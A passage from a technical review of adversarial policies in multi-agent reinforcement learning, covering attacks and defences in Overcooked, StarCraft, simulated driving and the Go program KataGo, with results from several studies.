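Li and colleagues also tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots on an indoor floor, which they believe was the first real-world test of an adversarial policy. The robots had learned in simulation to gather in one place, and the attacker had learned, also in simulation, to keep them apart. They ran ten trials of each attack. In the trials they photographed, attackers trained with rival methods drove away while the other nine robots gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine left the group and joined the attacker. The attacker's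 reward was significantly higher than under any rival method, but that reward measures the distance between all the robots, including the attacker, so the attacker earns some of it just by driving away. The real evidence that it influenced the others is the one robot, out of nine, that left the group.

### Partners with different habits

A partner can also spoil the result while trying to help. Much of the research on this uses Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together for a shared reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents by self-play and then paired them with a model that imitates human players. The agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it.

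That comparison is useful because the specially designed agents show what was achievable with the same partner, so any shortfall from their result is avoidable loss. Carroll and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern with real people. The better agents gained mainly by adapting to what the person was doing.

Self-play agents may cope somewhat better with people because people often share the agents' habits. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) studied situations in a ring-shaped kitchen where the right move depends on the partners' convention, such as which direction they walk. In half of these situations, the convention from plain self-play fitted human behaviour best. An agent that knew only this convention would have misjudged many of the other situations.

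A common remedy, called Fictitious Co-Play, trains the agent with a pool of partners taken from several self-play runs. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) explains that the pool includes copies saved early in training, so it has both clumsy and skilled partners. But a pool that varies in skill may still lack variety in preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup and earns no more reward. Every partner in the pool learns to cook onion soup, so when a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners spoils it.

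To test how well newer agents work with people, Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play with four kinds of agent. Only the agent trained with their method, CoMeDi, beat the average score with an expert human partner ($p = 0.045$). One result that close to the usual threshold is weak evidence when four agents are compared. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a larger test, in which 73 people played 200-step games with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. In both studies, the method being introduced ranked first.

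### When the adversary wrecks the task

Developers would prefer to find such incompatible habits before customers do. Training a partner to lower the agent's score, as Gleave and colleagues trained blockers to stop a runner, usually reveals nothing of interest in a cooperative game, because the partner learns to make the task fail. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*, meaning that the training objective makes an agent act against its own interest in the underlying game.

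They explain the problem with a small game of the following kind. Two people meet in a corridor and both get the reward shown.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right | Partner lies across the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to lower the reward lies down. The agent then gets a reward of −1 whatever it does, so the whole loss is unavoidable in the sense used above, and the agent learns nothing.

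Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be *rational*, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that its partner might have. If $O$ is the adversary's hostile objective, it solves

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} O(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi',$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. Lying in the corridor is never a best response, so the constraint rules it out. Keeping right is the best response to somebody who keeps right. Against an agent that always keeps left, the adversary now keeps right, the reward is 0, and the agent could raise it by changing sides. If both go on learning, the agent ends up choosing each side half the time, which earns 0.5 with any rational partner. (In a game that lasts longer than one move, it could watch its partner and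 do better.)

Checking the constraint directly would mean searching through all possible partners. *Rational Policy Gradient* (RPG) avoids this by adding a third agent, the *manipulator*. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game, where it learns to maximize its own reward and never receives the hostile objective. The manipulator plays so that the habits the adversary learns will fail with the victim. In the corridor, if the victim keeps left, the manipulator would keep right, and the adversary would learn to do the same.

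To do this, the manipulator has to work out how its own play changes what the adversary learns. Let $\theta$ be the adversary's weights, $\phi$ the manipulator's, and $\eta$ the step size. One round of training is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta, \phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi J_\nu(\theta'),$$

where $J$ is the reward that the adversary earns with the manipulator and $J_\nu(\theta')$ is the victim's reward with the updated adversary. Since $\theta'$ depends on $\phi$, the manipulator can differentiate through the adversary's learning step. The adversary also plays a small share of its games with the victim, still trying to score well. Otherwise it might fail with the victim merely because it had never met such a partner. After training, the manipulator is no longer needed.

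In one small Overcooked kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself but only 4.6 when paired with an adversary trained by RPG. The self-play agent had learned to circle the kitchen clockwise with a partner doing the same. The adversary walked anticlockwise, which would also work if both cooks did it, but here they blocked each other and stood still.

Self-sabotage had also distorted earlier work on training varied partners. Methods such as CoMeDi look for policies that score well with themselves and badly with one another, on the theory that policies that score badly together follow different conventions. In the same kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues found that policies trained by CoMeDi scored 220 with themselves and 2 with each other. The low score came from policies blocking the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't serve anything, not from different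 conventions. Policies trained by a version of this approach built on RPG scored 240 both with themselves and with each other, which suggests that this kitchen leaves little room for incompatible conventions without deliberate sabotage. CoMeDi's good result with people came from a different kitchen, so both findings can be right.

However, the rationality constraint has a loophole. If $\pi'$ itself blocks the dispenser for the whole game, the pair earns nothing whatever the other cook does, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to $\pi'$. Lauffer and colleagues' agents did not exploit this, perhaps because an agent learns nothing from a partner with whom it always scores zero.

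Another of their attacks closes the loophole by searching for a partner with whom the victim does badly but another agent does well, which means the victim's loss is avoidable. They tried it in a game where two agents must collect coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. A self-play agent that had earned 0.98 in training earned 0.96 against the basic RPG adversary, but only 0.16 against this one. A developer who had used only the basic RPG attack would therefore have thought the agent was safe. Plain adversarial training produced a partner that drove the score to zero by not collecting any coins.

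*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids sabotage more simply, by limiting the adversary to partners that a generative model can produce. The researchers tested their agents with 40 people. Lauffer and colleagues' scores come from pairs of trained programs, so they don't show that RPG helps an agent work with humans.

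### Bystanders and other cars

Traffic is partly competitive and partly cooperative. Drivers have their own destinations, but they all want to avoid crashing, and they rely on conventions much like those in the corridor. Cars that learned to drive only with one another could settle on either side of the road and score equally well in training. A group that settled on the left would be dangerous on a road where everyone else drives on the right.

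Peng and colleagues study attacks by *neutral* agents, which are neither opponents nor teammates. These agents share the victims' surroundings but take no direct part in their task. This removes the doubt about Lin and colleagues' experiment, because the victims don't lose a member. The setup also fits an attacker who can put a car on the road but can't take control of anyone else's.

A neutral attacker doesn't know the victims' rewards and sees only what is near it. It does find out at the end of each episode whether the victims succeeded. Peng and colleagues therefore train a network with a memory to turn the attackers' own observations into a reward at every step. They adjust it until the step rewards add up to the final result:

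$$L = \Big(R_{\text{final}} - \sum_{t} M(o_t)\Big)^2,$$

where $M(o_t)$ is the network's estimate at step $t$. An attacker can then learn which moments contributed to a failure without waiting for the end.

The tests covered four StarCraft battles and two driving scenes. In the highway scene, three attacking cars faced three victims, with two other vehicles present. In the intersection scene, three attackers faced one victim, again with two other vehicles.

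| Victims' success rate | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1 unit against 1 | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, 1 large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, 8 against 8 | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of 10 | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% |

The StarCraft victims had learned to win while training among bystanders that moved completely at random, so odd movement nearby is not enough to explain their defeats. This makes bystanders more like opponents than teammates. Much of the loss was also avoidable in at least one battle, where the victims' success rate under attack rose from 0% to 80% after Peng and colleagues retrained them against the same attackers.

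It's harder to say what went wrong on the highway, where a car fails if it crashes, arrives too late or breaks a traffic rule. Three cars driving side by side can delay any driver, and no driver can avoid every car that swerves across its path, so some of the fall from 100% to 12% may have been unavoidable. But three attackers trained with a more conventional reward did much less damage on the same highway, so the mere presence of three extra cars can't have caused most of the failures. Masking the victims' view of the attackers, as in the robot games, would help to separate the effects of obstruction and confusion. At the intersection, the victim was already a weak driver, failing in 28% of runs without any attack.

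All the driving took place in Highway-env, a simulator with simplified vehicle motion and background drivers. It leaves out cameras and laser sensors and gives its cars a clean description of the surrounding traffic instead. The results don't show how often such failures happen on public roads. The physical evidence for these attacks still comes only from Li and colleagues' ten small robots, which learned in simulation and kept the weakness when they ran on a real floor.

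## Which defences work, and how well?

Peng and colleagues tested their retrained StarCraft team against the same attackers it had just trained with. Most defences pass that test, but it provides little evidence of how they will perform against the next attacker, which will train against the retrained policy and search for weaknesses that remain.

A fairer test freezes the defended policy and trains a new attacker against it. The tester needs to measure the attacker's win rate, how much training the attack took, and how much the defence weakened the policy against ordinary opponents. Suppose the developer of the invented runner retrains it against prone blockers alone. It learns to run straight and beats them in 70% of races instead of 10%. A new attacker would stand up and win 40% of races, so the runner's worst case has improved from losing 90% to losing 40%. But its win rate against the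 usual, mostly upright blockers has fallen from 89% to 60%. A developer who tested it only against prone blockers would miss both the new attack and this drop.

### Three measures of robustness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) is a large study of defences built around this kind of test. It uses Go because defence should be easiest there. Go programs are far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and a player can be perfectly safe without being weaker. The defenders also knew to expect the cyclic attack on KataGo. The study defines robustness in three ways.

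A program is *human-robust* if an ordinary player could not improve its results by taking over some of its moves. More exactly, an observer who knows everything about the game chooses when a person of ordinary skill decides in the program's place. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome. The definition needs the observer because people can't tell in advance where a program will go wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing dead stones and so happen to remove the ones an attacker was going to use.

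*Training-compute robustness* is the price of an attack. For a victim $\pi$ and a level $p$, it is

$$C_p(\pi) = \min\{\text{compute to train } \pi_\alpha : \Pr(\pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\},$$

where the attacker $\pi_\alpha$ may use no more computing per move than the victim. Any successful attack puts an upper limit on this number. No experiment can put a lower limit on it, because somebody may find a cheaper attack tomorrow. At $p = 0.5$ there is also a ceiling that applies to every program: an attacker could repeat the victim's own training and win half the games with the copy. An attack is therefore only interesting on this measure if it costs much less than the victim did.

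*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with the victim's improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against an adversary than against the copy, the victim is bad at correcting the kind of mistake the adversary exploits.

### Retraining against one attacker or several

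The simplest defence is to keep training the victim against the opponent that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass, and it cut the adversary's win rate from about 87% to about 10%. However, the retrained runner played worse against ordinary blockers, and repeating the attack on it produced a new adversary that beat it.

Training only against the adversary damages the runner's ordinary play because the same weights produce its behaviour against every blocker, and nothing in that training preserves the old skill. Mixing in ordinary games reduces the damage but slows learning about the attack. The new adversary is the more serious problem, because no mixture of old opponents includes it.

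An older defence is to train against an adversary from the start. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to move while a second policy applied forces to their bodies, alternating between training the robot and training the second policy. These robots coped better than ordinarily trained ones when the researchers changed a robot's mass or the friction of the ground. The forces were a substitute for the differences between a simulator and the real world, so the results are mainly evidence about unfamiliar physics rather than about opponents with bodies and strategies of their own, which can do things that limited forces can't.

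Czempin and Gleave suspected that earlier defences had failed because the victim met too few kinds of adversary. They trained victims against a population of opponents in Simple Push and Laser Tag, then trained new adversaries to attack them and counted the training steps until the attack succeeded. Attacks on these victims took more training, and larger populations tended to give more protection, but the defence does not rule out a successful attack. Both games are small compared with Go, and a population that covers most of the possible tricks in Simple Push may cover a negligible share of those in a larger game.

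### What the formal guarantees cover

Two groups have tried to replace this guesswork with proofs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, treat robust training as a search for a Nash equilibrium among all possible policies, and prove a lower limit on the trained agent's performance against any adversarial policy in a two-player competitive game. (Some of them had also designed the attack that subtracts the victim's reward.)

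A short argument shows why being near an equilibrium gives such a limit. Suppose that training ends with a policy $\pi$ and an opponent $\sigma$ in a zero-sum game of value $v$, and that neither side could gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching to something else. Then for every opponent $o$,

$$J(\pi, o) \;\ge\; J(\pi,\sigma) - \epsilon \;\ge\; v - 2\epsilon.$$

The first step holds because $\sigma$ is within $\epsilon$ of the most damaging opponent. The second holds because some reply to $\sigma$ earns at least $v$, and $\pi$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best reply. For the invented runner, with $v = 0.633$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, no blocker could push the win rate below 61.3%.

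Like any equilibrium guarantee, this one covers every opponent, but not teammates, third parties or an attacker who tampers with observations. The larger difficulty is that a developer can't know $\epsilon$ without knowing how well the best possible attacker would do, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that allows for an attacker with only partial control over the other agent, as when somebody interferes with a machine that otherwise follows its normal program. The defence trains the attacker and the victim together, with the attacker learning much faster, so that the victim always improves against an opponent close to the worst it could face. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training converges to the most robust victim policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially.

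That covers only the end point of an idealised training run, against attackers with the assumed degree of control. It does not certify any particular finished network. It also requires an attacker that keeps up with the victim, which in Go turned out to take the most resources.

### KataGo's hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began repairing the program soon after the cyclic attack appeared. In December 2022, he set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the attack, so that both sides had to play on with a ring already on the board. As Go players found other versions of the attack, he added positions from those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. This addresses the coverage problem directly and needs very few games.

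Training on the special positions stopped the original cyclic adversary from winning. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the repaired network of May 2023, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. By December 2023, KataGo had trained on the special positions for a full year. Tseng and colleagues then trained a "continuous adversary", so called because they kept updating its victim to the latest KataGo network during training. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its training, including that of the earlier adversaries it was built on, took 13% as much computing as KataGo's.

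They also found a new kind of attack by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. The resulting *gift adversary* was trained with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although KataGo was already superhuman at 64. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones to capture one in return, but the recapture is illegal because it would recreate an earlier board position. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead then comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, and even though the exchange would have gained it nothing without the rule.

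Extra search defeats the gift attack, whose win rate falls sharply beyond about 1,024 visits. The damage comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a somewhat longer search finds it. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand, could carry out the gift attack when KataGo used no search but failed when it used 256 and 512 visits.

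In February 2024 David Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training data. The May 2024 network won all 200 test games against the gift adversary at 512 visits, and the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, the *big adversary*, named after its large, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

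They give its training compute as 9% of KataGo's, but most of that went into earlier adversaries that already existed. The new training took 293 days of work on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is 0.7% of the roughly 41,500 days for KataGo. The 0.7% applies to an attacker who starts from published adversaries, and the 9% to one who has to start from scratch.

The repairs evidently improved KataGo's play in the particular positions it trained on more than its general defence against cyclic attacks. A person who understands one cyclic attack can stop all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is lost. KataGo trained on rings for well over a year and still misjudged rings of a different shape.

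### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair leads to a new attack, a developer might keep repairing the network until new attacks fail. Tseng and colleagues tried this, starting from the unrepaired 2022 network. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. After nine rounds, the last adversary attacked the last version of KataGo, which had not been trained against it.

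The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Self-play games yield twice as much data, so about 90% of the data came from self-play. In trial runs, KataGo often lost much of its normal strength when the self-play share was 80% or less, while a share of 95% or more slowed the defence. The defence still weakened the final victim, which lost 66% of games to the undefended 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 107 rating points, but it remained far stronger than any human.

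Within each round, the victims soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary they were training with, and they could still beat the earlier ones. But they seldom reached 100%, which is odd given how badly the adversary plays, and they still lost often with only 4 visits.

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversary's total training compute was 26% of the victim's. That percentage includes the compute for all the earlier adversaries in the victim's total, since the victim trained against them. If only the victim's own training counts, the figure is about 33%.

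All nine adversaries attacked rings. They differed mostly in the group inside the ring. One built a very large inside group, while others used small groups or groups with places where the two players could keep recapturing a stone. The last one preferred a tiny diamond of stones. A person would see these as variations on one trick and find them equally easy to stop, but a victim that had learned to handle some of them could still lose to the next.

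The attackers' narrow range is a weakness of the method. Each adversary started from the previous one and tended to refine what already worked, so the victim saw a long series of related attacks instead of a broad sample. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the defenders' 282, and still fell behind in several rounds. In the theorem of Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker stays close to the best response throughout.

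A defence can seem to work because the adversaries trained against it were weak. In those rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth victims seemed much safer than the others, because the adversaries trained against them did poorly once the victim used 16 or more visits. But the ninth adversary beat all three, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training. A study that stopped after the eighth round could have mistakenly reported a working defence.

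An attacker can get stuck if it starts against too strong an opponent, because it has hardly any wins to learn from. In the fourth round, Tseng and colleagues moved the attacker on to a victim with 64 visits, but the attacker won only 3% of games and showed no sign of improving. They restarted it against the same victim with 4 visits and raised the number of visits step by step, which worked much better. They estimate that training against an unfinished version of the victim wasted 420 GPU-days.

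The best test of the final victim used attackers from outside the series. One attacker started from the early adversary that did not build rings, but it rediscovered them anyway. In this *atari attack*, the adversary surrounds a ring of KataGo's stones while many of its own stones are one move from capture. It then threatens to cut the ring, and KataGo makes the natural connecting move, which fills the ring's last liberty. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones instead.

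This attacker, trained with 5% of the victim's training compute, won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits per move. Another, which begins by passing several times and was trained with 9%, won 91%. When the victim used 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. Tests with less search mostly rule out the attackers' larger search, 600 visits per move, as the reason they win at 512. The attacker that begins by passing was just as successful with 64 visits, and the atari attacker still won 13% of games with no search.

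### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

David Wu suspected that convolution causes the network to misjudge rings. If so, a different kind of network might avoid the problem without being trained on any attacks. *Beyond the Board* explains that a vision transformer seemed promising because it processes the whole board at once.

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and training method, but replaced the middle of the network with a transformer of up to 16 layers. It trained only on its own self-play games and those of its smaller predecessors, so it could not have inherited the error from KataGo's games. They estimated that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. A version using 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals.

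The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also did well against a convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues had trained as a control, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

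This attack took 467% of the transformer's training compute, including the compute for the original adversary. The new part alone took about 73%. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, against tens of thousands for KataGo. The result therefore doesn't show that the transformer can be exploited from scratch with little compute. But the transformer badly fails the test of human robustness, and Pelrine found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat by hand, even at 65,536 visits.

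The test shows that the error doesn't require convolution. It's harder to rule out that 16 layers are too few to follow a large ring. Tseng and colleagues looked for signs of this on smaller boards, where following a ring takes less work. The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board. On an 11-by-11 board, they built a position that Black was winning, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly.

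A much deeper transformer or some other design might still do better, as they acknowledge. They mention that another group's hybrid of convolution and transformer layers was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable. They mainly suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, but their experiment changed only the network, so it cannot separate the effect of self-play from a more general limitation of neural networks. No one trained this transformer on cyclic positions either. It might learn from them faster than a convolutional network does, or it might memorise shapes in the same way.

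### How much did the defences achieve?

None of the defended programs is human-robust, because each loses to attacks that an amateur could stop with an ordinary move. The other two measures show some progress. The table gives the results for the cyclic adversary trained against each network.

| Victim | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search | Attacker's total training, GPU-days | Share of victim's training |
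|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 | 26% |

(The share for the original attack is lower than the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported, presumably because the two studies estimate KataGo's training compute differently.)

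Attacks on the defended networks took between 1.7 and 3.3 times as much compute as the original attack, and won less often. For KataGo's own networks, attack compute as a share of the network's training compute hardly changed, because training those networks had also taken more compute. These figures cover only the attacks that people have found, so they don't show the least compute needed to beat each network. For example, the big adversary needed about a quarter as much new training as the continuous adversary, yet won more often against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits (35% against 27%), even though it had trained against a later network.

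More search helps the defended networks more than it helped the undefended one. For the undefended network, each doubling of visits cut the attacker's win rate by an average of roughly 2 percentage points over the about 11 doublings from 4,096 to ten million visits. For the defended networks, each doubling between 4,096 and 65,536 visits cut it by 4 to 10 points. Win rates don't fall in a straight line, so this is only a rough comparison.

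Doubling the search hurts ordinary opponents much more. According to the KataGo training site, doubling the speed is worth about 150 to 250 rating points, which would cut an equal opponent's win rate from 50% to 19–30%. The gain is probably smaller at very high visit counts, but Tseng and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, since every defended program needs more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself. Extra search works fairly well against the gift and atari attacks.

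The repairs made some versions of the attack much harder for a human to carry out, but easier versions still worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits when he imitated the continuous adversary. When he imitated the big adversary instead, he beat the same network on his third attempt, even at 4,096 visits.

Perhaps the most encouraging result is that a developer who learns of an attack can block it with much less compute than the attack required. Each round of defence took about 31 GPU-days on average, against 568 for the attack. A program that receives new weights every few weeks is therefore a harder target than one whose weights are frozen. But the developer has to learn of the attack first, and anyone still running the old network stays exposed.

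Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a victim can train against many more of them, or finding training methods that generalise better from a few. They also mention updating the victim while an attacker is still learning, and training against a growing collection of strategies, as in the method Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017. Nobody has tested these proposals against cyclic attacks in full-sized Go. The last one looks less promising because Lanctot and colleagues' method performed poorly in Rudolph and colleagues' tests.

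### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since Tseng and colleagues last tested it. They attacked the strongest network of its size from May 2024, but not a larger type of network introduced that month, because running it would have taken extra engineering. Training has continued since then, and by June 2026 the run had collected about 95 million training games. In April 2026, it started using a new, still larger network for self-play.

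KataGo has gained features that relate to the problem only indirectly. In October 2025 the developers added an experimental memory for analysis, which is off by default. If a user steps forward through a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, KataGo is far more likely to find that move when the user steps back to the earlier position. This could help someone who is studying a ring and already suspects a mistake, but it doesn't help during a game, when nobody steps forward and back. The May 2026 release, described in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), adds experimental support for training transformers.

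The developers have since released transformer networks, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis. AI Sensei promises significantly stronger analysis with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but this is a vendor's claim about ordinary positions. The 2024 transformer was vulnerable without any special training, so changing the network is unlikely to be enough by itself. The new networks may do better if they learned from KataGo's recent games, which presumably still include the cyclic positions.

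There is no known test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against a newly trained adversary. The program's published ratings don't measure how well the networks would resist one, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, none of which was trained to exploit another.
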